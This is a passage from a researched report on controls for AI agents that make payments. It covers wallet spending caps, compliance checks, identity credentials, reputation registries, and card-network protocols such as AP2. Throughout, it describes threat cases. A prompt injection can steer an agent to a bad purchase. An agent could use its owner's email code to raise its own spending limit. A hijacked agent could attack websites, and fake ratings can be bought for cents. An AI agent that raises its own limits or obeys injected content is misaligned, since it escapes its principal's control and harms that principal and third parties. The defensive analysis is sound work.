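The modules can also fail. Egyed and colleagues warn that a malicious module could drain an account or lock it permanently, and that removing a module may leave behind old permissions that could take effect again if the owner reinstalls it. GitLab's *Alchemy Non-SMA and Webauthn Account Security Advisory* also lists a flaw that made it possible to bypass an allowlist module. Prompt injection can't make fixed code ignore a rule, but a bug in a popular module may expose every account that uses it.

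### Circle's agent wallet

Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, offers a wallet for agents that applies similar limits through its own service. According to Circle's documentation, the signing key exists as two shares, both needed to sign. The agent never gets either share, and Circle can't move the money without the user. Circle also screens every transfer for sanctions before sending it to the blockchain, so the wallet enforces a payment-law duty as well as the principal's limits.

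A user who sets a custom limit must cap the agent's spending per payment, per day, per week and per month. Without a custom limit, the agent can spend up to 100 USDC a month. The user can also list the recipients and contracts that the agent may or may not pay, and Circle emails a code to confirm each change. None of the caps limits the total the agent can spend over time. If the firm set the monthly cap at $500 and the wallet held $1,000, the agent could spend all of it in two months. To limit total spending to $500, the firm would have to put only that amount in the wallet or lower the cap as the agent spends.

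Circle checks only requests that go through its service. If the agent has already given a trading contract an allowance of 200 USDC, that contract can collect the money directly from the blockchain, even after the firm tightens its rules. Circle reduces the risk by counting the full allowance against the cap when the agent grants it. Alchemy's *Supported permissions for session keys* presents checks on the blockchain as safer because they don't depend on an outside engine. Circle's approach requires more trust in Circle, but it lets the company update its sanctions screening without asking every user to install new code.

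### The Singapore prototype

Wallet limits mainly protect the principal. Programmable compliance uses similar methods to enforce legal duties, through coded checks that must pass before a payment settles. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype built for agents. See works at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, and Tan works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, but the views in the paper are their own.

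In the prototype, a buyer's agent agrees a purchase with a seller's agent and signs an x402-style payment authorisation. A compliance agent submits the authorisation to a contract called a policy wrapper, which runs the relevant checks and returns PASS, FAIL or PENDING. The payment settles immediately on a PASS, while on a PENDING no money moves until someone supplies the missing evidence. The blockchain records the result and links it to the transaction.

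See and Tan demonstrated two payments. In the first, the sanctions check and the source-of-funds check both returned PASS, and the money moved without any further step. In the second, the payment exceeded the threshold above which the buyer had to show where the money came from, so the wrapper returned PENDING. The compliance agent proposed splitting the payment. The part that met the existing conditions settled, and the rest went into escrow, a contract that holds money until a condition is met. With a threshold of $1,000, for example, the seller might receive $1,000 of a $1,500 payment while the other $500 is held. The compliance agent released the remainder after the buyer submitted a statement about the source of the funds.

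The demonstrations are good evidence that the components work together, and that a coded check can request more evidence instead of refusing a payment. See and Tan didn't measure how many payments the system could handle, what the checks cost or how often they were wrong. They also didn't test whether an attacker could deceive the agents or exploit the contracts, and neither demonstration followed a payment that returned FAIL.

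The split payment also needs more thought before anyone relies on it. Money launderers often divide payments to stay below reporting thresholds. Escrow holds the second part until the evidence arrives, but the seller keeps the first part even if it never does. If the stablecoin also allows direct transfers, an agent with its own key could bypass the wrapper.

### Permissioned tokens and embedded supervision

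A permissioned token closes that last gap because its contract checks every transfer, whichever wallet sends it. The best-known standard is ERC-3643, which the company Tokeny developed mainly for securities such as shares and bonds. Before a transfer, the token's contract looks up the recipient in a register of verified identities and checks that a trusted party has vouched for the required facts, such as the recipient's country. A separate compliance contract can apply rules to the whole token, such as a maximum number of investors. The issuer's representatives can also freeze holdings or take them back from a thief.

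This would protect an agent's principal by preventing a prompt injection from sending money to an unverified stranger. But the agent could still overpay a verified seller, and every small web service that wanted the agent's business would have to join the register first.

Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed a less intrusive use of the blockchain in *Embedded Supervision* (2019). A supervisor would check firms' compliance by automatically reading a market's ledger, instead of waiting for firms to collect data and send reports. For example, the supervisor could compare a bank's holdings of tokenised assets with the capital it must keep. Auer argued that this would work only if reversing ledger entries cost more than anyone could gain from it, and if courts and other institutions made sure that the tokens matched real claims.

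Embedded supervision monitors payments without interfering with them. A supervisor who applied it to agents could spot a sudden rise in payments to one seller without delaying anyone's $40 purchase, and a software error wouldn't block an honest buyer. However, any harm would already have happened by the time someone acted, and the supervisor would still need to find the agent's principal.

A public ledger may also reveal more than a firm wants its competitors to know. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (De Simone, Goodell and Samakovitis, 2026) proposes a digital asset that carries its own evidence of compliance. Users hold the asset themselves, and a transfer is valid only if an authorised service has signed a statement that it meets the rules. The ledger records only cryptographic commitments to the asset's state, and the system has no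 back door for identifying the payer. If nobody can link a payer's transactions, the payment system can't easily add them up, so a rule for an agent such as the $500 budget would probably have to stay in the wallet.

### Which rules can be code

In plain pseudocode, the rules for the firm's agent might look like this. The $100 limit per payment is an extra precaution.

```
when the agent asks to pay AMOUNT to SELLER:

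    if the agent's key has expired or been revoked:      refuse
    if SELLER is not on the approved list:               refuse
    if AMOUNT is more than $100:                         refuse
    if SPENT + AMOUNT is more than $500:                 refuse

    if there is no valid sanctions clearance for SELLER: refuse
    if AMOUNT is above the evidence threshold
       and there is no valid source-of-funds statement:  hold

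    if the machines will be used for break-ins:          refuse

    add AMOUNT to SPENT
    pay SELLER
```

The wallet has all the information it needs for the four checks in the first group. The amount and recipient are part of the payment, so the agent can't misstate them without changing how much it pays or to whom. The total and the approved list are in the account's records, and the blockchain supplies the time. Someone still has to confirm at the start that the listed address belongs to the cloud company.

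For the sanctions and source-of-funds checks, the wallet needs an attestation, which is a signed statement from an outside party. Code can check who signed it, whether it has expired and whether it covers this payment, but not whether it is true. Proof that someone controls an address is also weaker than proof of identity. De Simone and colleagues point out that a signed message or a tiny test payment shows only that a person has the key.

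Unlike the others, the line about break-ins depends on purpose, which the payment data don't show. Even if the cloud company vouched for the customer, its statement could be wrong an hour later, because the agent pays before it uses the machines.

The same test applies to other rules that a principal or legislature might want:

| Rule | What the check needs | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
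| At most one payment a day | Time of the last payment | The wallet's records |
| At most $500 a month across all the firm's wallets | Which wallets belong to the firm | An identity provider or shared register |
| At most $500 when paying in ether | The current exchange rate | A trusted price feed |
| No gambling | The seller's line of business | A bank or processor that has vetted the seller |
| Pay only if the machines work | Whether the service met the contract | Automated tests for simple faults, judgment for disputes |
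| Get good value | What the firm needs and what else is on offer | Judgment by the firm, perhaps with an AI model's help |

Gong recommends a similar division. He would enforce spending caps, time windows and lists of approved counterparties as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's other software misbehaves. Judgments about whether a seller is appropriate would stay off the blockchain, with signed logs, thresholds for unusual behaviour and a person to handle doubtful cases. Rules on a blockchain can be rigid, expensive to run and too public for a firm that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers. Gong thinks zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a payment met a rule without revealing the rule, may eventually help with privacy.

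### Changing the rules and correcting mistakes

A limit protects the firm only if the agent can't change it. In Coinbase's agent wallet, only the user can set spending limits, through a screen that the agent can't reach. Cobo, another wallet company, fixes the limits once an agreement between user and agent takes effect. *AESP* requires human approval for any change that widens an agent's permissions, with a fingerprint or face scan for the most serious changes. Circle's emailed code is probably weaker if the agent can read its owner's email, because the agent could use the code to raise its own limit.

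Smart-contract wallets have a similar weakness if the firm grants an unrestricted session key. Alchemy warns that such a key can replace the account's code and change its owner in a single transaction, so its guide recommends listing the functions that a key may use. If the list lets an agent pay sellers but not edit the account, the agent can't remove its own budget.

When rules are built into a token, the issuer or its appointed managers can change them, and the holder may have no say. See and Tan don't specify who would write or update the policies in a working version of their system. This matters a great deal for conduct rules, because whoever controls the policy wrapper could add a ban that applied to every payment passing through it. Adding the ban might take only minutes, but who has the authority to do so is a legal question.

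How a mistaken refusal is corrected also depends largely on who can change the rule. If the agent needs a $120 machine and the limit per payment is $100, the firm can raise the limit and tell the agent to try again. MetaMask's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for another agent wallet, describes how a payment flagged by a security scan waits for the owner's approval by phone or email instead of being refused. MetaMask also covers eligible losses of up to $10,000 a month on transactions that it deemed safe. This compensates users when the scan misses a threat, but not when it delays a good purchase.

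A mistaken sanctions match is harder to fix because the firm shouldn't be able to approve its own payment. Someone at the screening company or the token issuer has to compare the records and clear the seller. With a permissioned token, a seller whose identity statement has expired needs a new one from a party the issuer trusts. Either process could take days, and the agent may have lost the machines it wanted to rent by then.

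Payers benefit from knowing which rule blocked a payment. Egyed and colleagues recommend that an account pass on the error data from the module that refused a request. A firm could then tell whether a key had expired or a seller was missing from its approved list, and so whether to fix its own settings or contact someone else. To correct an outside attestation, the firm would also need to know who signed it and have a way to challenge the decision.

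## Designs that identify agents and who answers for them

Caps across several wallets, lasting bans and ordinary liability all depend on knowing who is behind an agent. Identity systems could supply this information, but "identity" can mean several things. If an agent tries to rent $40 of machine time from a cloud company, the company might want to know which software is acting, who built it, who its principal is, and what the principal has authorised it to do.

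Answering one question well may do little to answer the others. A firm might run a well-tested model that has no authority to spend money, and a fraudster's agent might have valid authority from a shell company. Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties with separate obligations in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider that runs the agent, the payment startup and the bank. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports his count. It is a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs a worldwide system of company identifiers.

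### Signatures, credentials and revocation

The signatures that approve blockchain payments can also support identity checks. A firm signs a message with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved that exact message. The check fails if someone changes $40 to $400 after signing, but the signature doesn't show who holds the key.

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that links a firm's name to its public key. An issuer, such as a bank, signs it after checking the firm's papers. The firm shows the credential to a cloud company, which checks the bank's signature and asks the firm to sign a fresh message to prove that it holds the matching secret key. The cloud company doesn't have to call the bank.

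Issuers also need a way to cancel credentials. They can set an expiry date or publish a status list for sellers to check. Checking the list for every payment takes time, so a seller may save the result and reuse it. If the seller reuses it for an hour, an agent that pays ten times a second could make 36,000 payments on a cancelled credential. GLEIF leaves open how old a saved result may be and who bears the loss from such payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol, which checks the agent's status at every transaction against its organisation's record of who may do what. The protocol then reserves the amount against the agent's limits and issues a single-use credential.

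### Agent IDs and delegated authority

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving AI systems IDs similar to aircraft tail numbers. Each ID would refer to an "instance", roughly one user's session with a system, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and link to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents and any other agents it had created. If a firm's agent started ten helpers and one of them began attacking websites, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent.

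The companies that run AI systems for users would issue these IDs. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments so far. They suggest that financial services could require IDs for large transactions, and that agents without IDs should still have access to services but with limits on how often they can make requests.

These IDs mainly tell a seller which software it is dealing with. For the principal and the agent's authority, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one service with an account at another. Their design has four steps:

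1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The seller checks that the tokens match and that the user hasn't revoked the delegation.

A firm could use the delegation token to let its agent spend up to $500 on rented computing power until Friday. South and colleagues argue against enforcing such limits through instructions in everyday language, which an AI model can misread or an attacker can override. A model can help translate the instructions into structured permissions, but the user should review them and ordinary software should enforce them.

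### Company credentials and open registries

GLEIF's design starts with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code that financial regulators already use to identify companies. A digitally signed version, the vLEI, links a company to its officers. GLEIF would add an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer would issue to an agent. A chief financial officer might use one to let a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a set amount for a month. The agent would send the whole chain of credentials with each instruction, so it would never need the company's bank password. The payment provider would check every credential before paying.

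GLEIF puts less weight on identifying the software, because an agent is a changing assembly of models, tools and data. It thinks controlling what the agent may do, and on whose authority, may be enough for now. This seems sensible for payments, since a seller can recover money from a company but not from a model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly proposes a designated human owner for every AI identity. GLEIF has a stake in this approach, because the system would rely on its own identifiers. The mandate credential is still a proposal, without an agreed data format or a standard way for payment providers to check it.

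Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is more open. Anyone can register an agent on a blockchain and receive a numbered token that points to a file about the agent's services. A second registry collects feedback from customers, and a third is meant to record independent checks of the agent's work. The standard identifies an agent's owner only by a blockchain address, and it doesn't cover payments.

| Design | Which software? | Who built it? | Who is the principal? | What may it do? |
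|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Identifier for each session | Linked system description | Usually known only to the company running the agent | Not the main purpose |
| Authenticated delegation | Agent's token | Optional details in that token | User's token | Delegation token |
| GLEIF's mandate | Agent's key | Not the main purpose | Company and officer credentials | Mandate credential |
| ERC-8004 | Numbered token | Agent's own description | Owner's address, perhaps anonymous | Outside the standard |

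### The state of official standards

These designs are not settled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asked for comments by April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on how to limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing that still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

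The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. It found that existing standards suit agents that work inside one organisation but leave gaps when agents work across organisations or pass their authority to other agents.

The European Union has a stronger legal base. Its rules on electronic identity have applied since 2016, and a 2024 law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by around the end of 2026. The EU is also developing a wallet for businesses. GLEIF argues that both wallets still need ways to pass authority to agents. In February 2026 WE BUILD, a consortium that includes Google Payments and Visa Europe, proposed extending the business wallet to agents but didn't specify a design. The card networks have moved faster with their own registers of agents, although Birch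 points out that registration with a card network isn't portable legal proof of who the principal is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too early to know whether agent identity systems would work at scale. A year later, there are more designs and many more agents, but still little evidence of how well these systems work in practice.

### Enforcing a conduct rule by suspension

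An identity system offers an indirect way to enforce a rule that payment data alone can't support, such as the ban on renting computers for break-ins:

1. A firm proves who it is to an approved issuer and registers its agent.
2. The issuer signs a credential that links the agent to the firm, on condition that the firm follows the rule.
3. Payment companies refuse any agent without a valid credential.
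4. A cloud company catches the agent guessing strangers' passwords and reports it.
5. Someone with the authority to do so reviews the evidence and suspends the credential, so the agent's next payment fails.

The payment company then only has to check that the credential is valid. But this check does not stop a first offence, and someone still has to judge whether the firm ordered the attack, lost control of its agent or had its credential stolen.

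The designs don't specify who that judge would be. GLEIF does name candidates to run the live checks on each payment: the buyer's bank, the payment rail, an identity network, a payment startup and the buyer itself. A buyer can reasonably check payments against its own budget, but it can't be trusted to enforce a ban that it wants to break.

The issuer also has to decide whether to suspend a single agent or the whole firm. A firm that loses one agent can register another, but suspending the firm stops all of its agents, including those that pay its suppliers, so a false accusation does far more damage. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could pass off an agent as somebody else's and get an innocent user blamed, and they advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence.

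Suspension also deters little if a replacement credential is cheap. An offender who earns $10,000 from each break-in can easily afford to set up a $500 shell company to get a new one. Stricter checks at registration would raise that cost for offenders, but also for honest small firms.

### Copied, borrowed and altered agents

A valid signature shows that an agent has access to a key, and people can copy both keys and software. A firm could run a hundred copies of its agent on one credential, or lend the credential to a stranger. A shared spending record can hold all the copies to one budget, but it doesn't prevent lending. A firm that lends its credential risks its reputation, but Chan and colleagues compare such lending to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to stop.

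ERC-8004 makes transfers even easier, because its identities are tokens that owners can sell. The registry records feedback under the agent's number, so a buyer would seem to acquire the agent's good reputation along with the token. Some transfers are innocent. For example, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one platform registered 6,975 identities on the Base blockchain and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

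A credential also doesn't prove which model is running. A firm could register a carefully tested model and replace it the next day. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a record of the code running inside it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes using such records to show that nobody has tampered with an agent. That would help, but many agents call a model on another company's servers, and a record signed on the firm's machine doesn't cover that model. GLEIF says that proving an agent is running in its authorised configuration "remains open".

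A credential is better evidence of who will answer for an agent than of how the agent will behave, because a prompt injection can make even the right model misbehave without changing the agent's code or credential. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could inspect an agent's history for such attacks and add a certificate to its ID, but the auditor would see everything the agent had read and written.

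### Manufactured reputation

An honest record of past behaviour might help a seller or buyer judge an unfamiliar agent. Xiong and colleagues examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had both a valid description file and a declared service. At least 98% of the feedback had no attached evidence of a payment or a completed task.

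The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another address. Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 80 and buyers look for at least 90. Ten ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90 and, at the median cost on Base of $0.0027 each, would cost less than three cents in total. A single rating of 190 would also raise it to 90, because the registry accepts numbers above 100.

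Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains as likely members of coordinated groups, because their addresses traced back to a shared first source of funds. Unrelated reviewers can also share a source, so these figures may be too high, although the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels. The researchers didn't establish that fake ratings had cost anyone money. The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's feedback and is designed for buyers to choose whose ratings to count, but the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

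*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had been registered by October, and proposes a way to limit the damage that fake reviews can do. Agents set limits on how much money they would trust one another with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller with enough room left to cover it. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's group, the group can put at most $20 at risk, however many fake members praise one another. Each payment uses up some of the room. Good or neutral feedback restores it, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

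In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible losses stayed within the cap. Approving a common payment cost roughly $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for an agent that buys data a fraction of a cent at a time. Someone also has to choose the trusted participants the network grows from. The cap protects buyers from bad sellers, but it doesn't protect strangers from a buyer who rents machines to attack them, and such a buyer may earn an excellent reputation by paying every seller promptly.

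### Privacy and selective disclosure

Suspension works only if somebody can connect an agent's purchases to a person or company. A record linking purchases to a household could reveal illnesses, politics and debts. South and colleagues note that an identity provider that handles every login can follow a user's agents from one service to another. Even an ID without a name can work like a tracking cookie if sellers share their records, and a government could force the company that runs the agent to reveal the user. In their later work on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use IDs to find particular people's agents and trick those agents into sending money.

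The usual reply to privacy concerns is selective disclosure, which lets a user prove one fact without revealing the rest. In one common method, the issuer scrambles each fact about the user with its own random number and signs the list of results. To buy wine, the user's agent reveals only "over 18" and its random number, so the name and address stay hidden. The seller scrambles the two together in the same way and checks that the result is on the signed list. Zero-knowledge proofs can similarly keep the size of an agent's budget private.

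This answers much of the objection, since a seller rarely needs a buyer's full identity and, as Birch points out, European data-protection law discourages collecting it. But if an agent shows two sellers the same signed list, they can still tell that they have the same customer. To prevent this, the issuer has to supply many single-use versions of the list or use proofs that can't be linked to each other. A card number or delivery address can also reveal who the buyer is.

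Enforcement also limits privacy, because somebody must be able to link a principal's pseudonyms to suspend one who uses a different pseudonym at every shop. GLEIF describes a planned feature of zERC20, a system for private token transfers, that would let the operator give investigators a key to one account's history after a binding legal request, without the account holder's consent. Such arrangements can keep purchases private from sellers and the public, but users still have to trust the operator and whoever can give it orders.

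### Agents without a sponsor

Xu proposes a design in which no human sponsors an agent or answers for it. The agent would generate its own keys, issue its own identity and start trading at once. Xu argues that people can't supervise millions of agents by hand, and that banks and courts were built for humans. The agent would put up its reputation as collateral, in place of savings or a legal name. Other parties could record its misconduct in signed "negative credentials" that would follow it permanently.

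The weakness is that the record is tied to the agent's keys, and an agent can generate new ones instantly. Reputation works as collateral only if rebuilding it costs more than the agent can gain by cheating, and on ERC-8004 rebuilding it costs a few cents. An agent's loss of reputation also doesn't compensate its victims. Gong keeps a person or institution as the legal principal and has the agent act within a bounded mandate. This leaves someone to sue and fits existing law better, but it excludes people who can't get formal identification and gives considerable power to those who issue it.

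The two approaches could coexist. Self-issued identities seem adequate when an agent buys a cent's worth of data and the seller delivers at once, because neither side has much to lose. The case for requiring a responsible principal is much stronger for larger sums, or for purchases such as computing power that can be used to hurt other people. But if the threshold depended on the size of each payment, agents could split a large purchase into small ones and use new addresses to hide that they had done so. The cloud company could cap its total sales to unidentified agents, but once attackers had used up the cap, it would have to turn away honest unidentified customers.

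## Card network rules and protocols that carry signed permissions

When an agent pays by card, a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity, so someone is answerable for the purchase. The payment also falls under the card networks' private rules on how sellers must classify a payment, what proof of consent a bank needs and, within the law, who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. The networks have now started to write rules for agents too.

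Card network rules bind banks directly and bind merchants through their contracts with acquirers, the banks that sign them up to accept cards. Visa publishes its rulebook, except for proprietary information and some security details, and refers merchants to their acquirer agreement for further requirements. Its risk standards make acquirers responsible for overseeing the merchants they sign up. A network can therefore impose a condition on millions of merchants by imposing it on their banks.

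Some ordinary card network rules already affect purchases by agents. American merchants may set a $10 minimum for credit cards, which could stop an agent from buying one database query at a time. Merchants may also ask a cardholder for identification but generally can't require it. A merchant that required every agent to identify its principal might need an exception, which Visa sometimes grants for fraud control.

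### Why an agent's purchase fits neither card category

Card networks sort payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the customer takes part when paying, for example by entering card details at checkout. In a merchant-initiated transaction, the seller charges a stored card later, with permission the customer gave earlier, as with a monthly subscription. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that the seller must link the later charge to the original one, using a code that Mastercard calls a Trace ID and Visa calls an Original Transaction Identifier. According to Visa, the link lets the issuer recognise each subscription and confirm that the customer consented to it.

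Suppose a firm tells its agent on Monday to rent a certain machine once the price falls to $40. On Thursday, a cloud company the firm has never used offers that price, and the agent buys. The purchase fits the cardholder-initiated category poorly because nobody from the firm is at the checkout. It doesn't fit the merchant-initiated category either, because the agent chose the seller after the firm gave its instructions, and there is no earlier payment to that seller to link to.

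If the agent's platform presents the purchase as cardholder-initiated, the next obstacle is authentication. EMV 3-D Secure, the card industry's standard for checking that an online buyer is the cardholder, gives the issuer's software up to 150 pieces of data about the device, browser, location and behaviour. Ideally the software approves the buyer from this data without a further check. But an agent often runs in a data centre and shows no typing rhythm or screen activity, so the issuer requires proof that a person is present, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't supply it, and the purchase times out. The issuer can't ignore these warning signs, because a thief's bot would produce much the same ones.

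FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds. A seller or payment platform can request authentication while the cardholder is away if it links the request to a permission the cardholder authenticated earlier. The second is an exemption for corporate payments made by virtual card or by a third party that holds the card, which suits a firm better than a household. Visa's Agentic Ready programme used passkeys, login credentials that a person typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan, to link each purchase to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This works well when the user approves the exact purchase. For a purchase made three days later, the seller and the bank also need a reliable record of what the user agreed to in advance.

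### What the networks require of agents

By April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, the Visa Core Rules expressly covered purchases by agents. They require identity verification that meets the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's platform for agent payments, and use of the platform's token in place of the card number. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) describes Visa's framework as rules for "agentic payment providers", companies that buy for consumers by following predetermined instructions. Visa thus treats the company behind the agent as an intermediary it can place duties on. The three lawyers note that most consumer regulation still assumes that customers and merchants deal directly with each other.

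In April, Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents. Its requirements for them were in product programmes such as Agent Pay. A bank handling a disputed agent purchase could therefore look up a rule on agents if the card was a Visa, but had to reason from older rules on stored cards and authentication if it was a Mastercard.

PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* reports that American Express has committed to back transactions made by registered agents. This financial backing gives developers a reason to register and accept the network's conditions even if no law requires it, because their customers get better protection.

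The Visa provisions that the two law firms describe cover the agent's identity, its credential and the role of the company behind it, but they don't restrict what the agent may buy.

### AP2 when the user is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, provides the missing record of consent through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now working to standardise the protocol. But Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of version 0.2 to examine for *Beyond the Mandate*, so they had to build their own.

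A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and with which card or account. Both start "open", as a set of limits, and end "closed", as approval of one exact purchase. Suppose the firm wants to rent either of two types of machine, from either of two approved cloud companies, for at most $50. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

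1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists the acceptable machines and sellers, and an open payment mandate that lists the same sellers and the $50 ceiling.
2. An approval screen called the trusted surface, which must not run on a language model, shows both mandates to someone at the firm. That person approves them, and the trusted surface signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use it, and an expiry time.
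3. The person leaves. The agent finds a machine for $40, and the cloud company signs a checkout that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the cloud company's checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order. Each also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other company that holds the card details. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
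6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the cloud company, which checks that the order matches the one it signed and falls within the firm's limits.
7. The cloud company's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The processor and the cloud company each return a signed receipt.

If a thief attached the payment mandate to a different order, the hashes would not match and the payment would fail.

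The check on items is stricter than a list of approved products. In an example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does an order without socks. The matching is harder when one product could satisfy two requests. Suppose the first request accepts red or blue shoes and the second accepts only red, and the order contains one pair of each. A careless program might assign the red pair to the first request, find nothing left for the second and refuse a valid order. AP2 suggests treating the problem as one of maximum flow, a standard method for finding the largest possible matching. The order passes if

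items matched = items requested = items in the order

where "items matched" is the largest number that any assignment can achieve.

A payment mandate can also allow repeated purchases within a total budget, but this works only if the checker has a record of everything the agent has spent under the mandate. If a firm's mandate had a $500 budget and let the agent pay through two credential providers, each might approve $300 unless they shared their records.

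Another protection depends partly on the agent's own software. The agent must not approve a second order under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Under AP2, ordinary code around the language model is meant to enforce this rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Stopping a dishonest agent depends on that optional check, because the agent could ignore the rule in its own software.

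AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to contain the damage. Aviv and colleagues show that a transaction with valid signatures can still differ from what the user intended if someone manipulated what the agent read. In the firm's case, a misleading web page could steer the agent to the worse of the two approved machines, and the purchase would still pass every check.

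The checks also assume that the user saw and approved the limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* offers two ways to establish this. An outside issuer can give the user a credential for signing mandates, or sellers and wallets can trust the agent's provider to sign only after getting the user's consent. The second is simpler, but it requires every seller and wallet to decide which providers to trust.

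AP2 deliberately splits the information. The seller sees the order, while the credential provider and the network see the payee, the amount, the payment method and the hash, but not normally the items. They can't work out the items from the hash by guessing likely orders, because the seller's signature adds a random element. In a dispute, the parties can bring the two mandates together and use the matching hashes to show that both mandates belong to the same purchase.

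A checker that refuses a mandate returns a signed receipt with an error code. An invalid signature or a clear breach of the limits ends the attempt. If the checker doesn't recognise a limit or can't evaluate it, the mandate also fails, but the seller or credential provider can bring the user back to approve the exact purchase.

### Approved agents and single-seller tokens

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, helps a shop tell an approved agent from a hostile bot. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the shop's website, and the shop rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the agent also indicates whether it is browsing or buying and whether its user already has an account with the shop,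 and that it can include payment data. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

FBT Gibbons writes that the protocol also rejects spending beyond the consumer's limits. But Visa's guide describes a check of the agent's signature, which can't by itself show whether the agent is over budget. Spending limits seem to be part of Visa Intelligent Commerce, which lets agents pay within limits that users set (Fintech News Singapore, 2026).

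Mastercard's Agent Pay also starts with registration. According to the Legal Context Protocol website, a registered agent gets a token that replaces the card number, and a changing security code sent in the ordinary card payment fields. A shop can then accept the agent without writing new software. This makes adoption easier, but a shop that changes nothing learns little about the agent.

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which handles the user's consent much like AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is still a draft, at version 0.1. The card issuer signs a credential that links the consumer to a card and lasts about a year. The consumer then signs a set of limits, and a further signed record shows that the agent's purchase fell within them. Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but product descriptions are only for information. The Paypers'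 *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that, when the consumer is away, the merchant can see enough to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

Stripe and OpenAI use a simpler method, the Shared Payment Token, in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to FBT Gibbons, the token works only at one merchant and for one cart total, and it keeps the card details from the AI model. If a prompt injection sends the agent to a different merchant, the token won't work there, but it doesn't protect against a bad purchase at the approved merchant for the approved amount.

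| System | Who sets the rule | Who checks it | What the checker sees | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User, through signed limits | Seller checks items, payment companies check payment | Seller sees the order, payment companies see payee, amount and a hash | Signed error, and sometimes a request for the user's approval |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, by approving agents | Seller or its web provider | Agent's signature and purpose (browsing or buying), optional payment data | Seller decides how to treat the agent |
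| Agent Pay | Mastercard, through registration | Card network, and web providers for the agent's identity | Token and security code | Probably an ordinary card decline |
| Verifiable Intent | User, through signed limits | Seller and payment companies | Limits and the agent's signed purchase | Seller may ask the user to confirm |
| Shared Payment Token | User, by approving a purchase | Probably the payment processor | Seller and amount | Payment fails |

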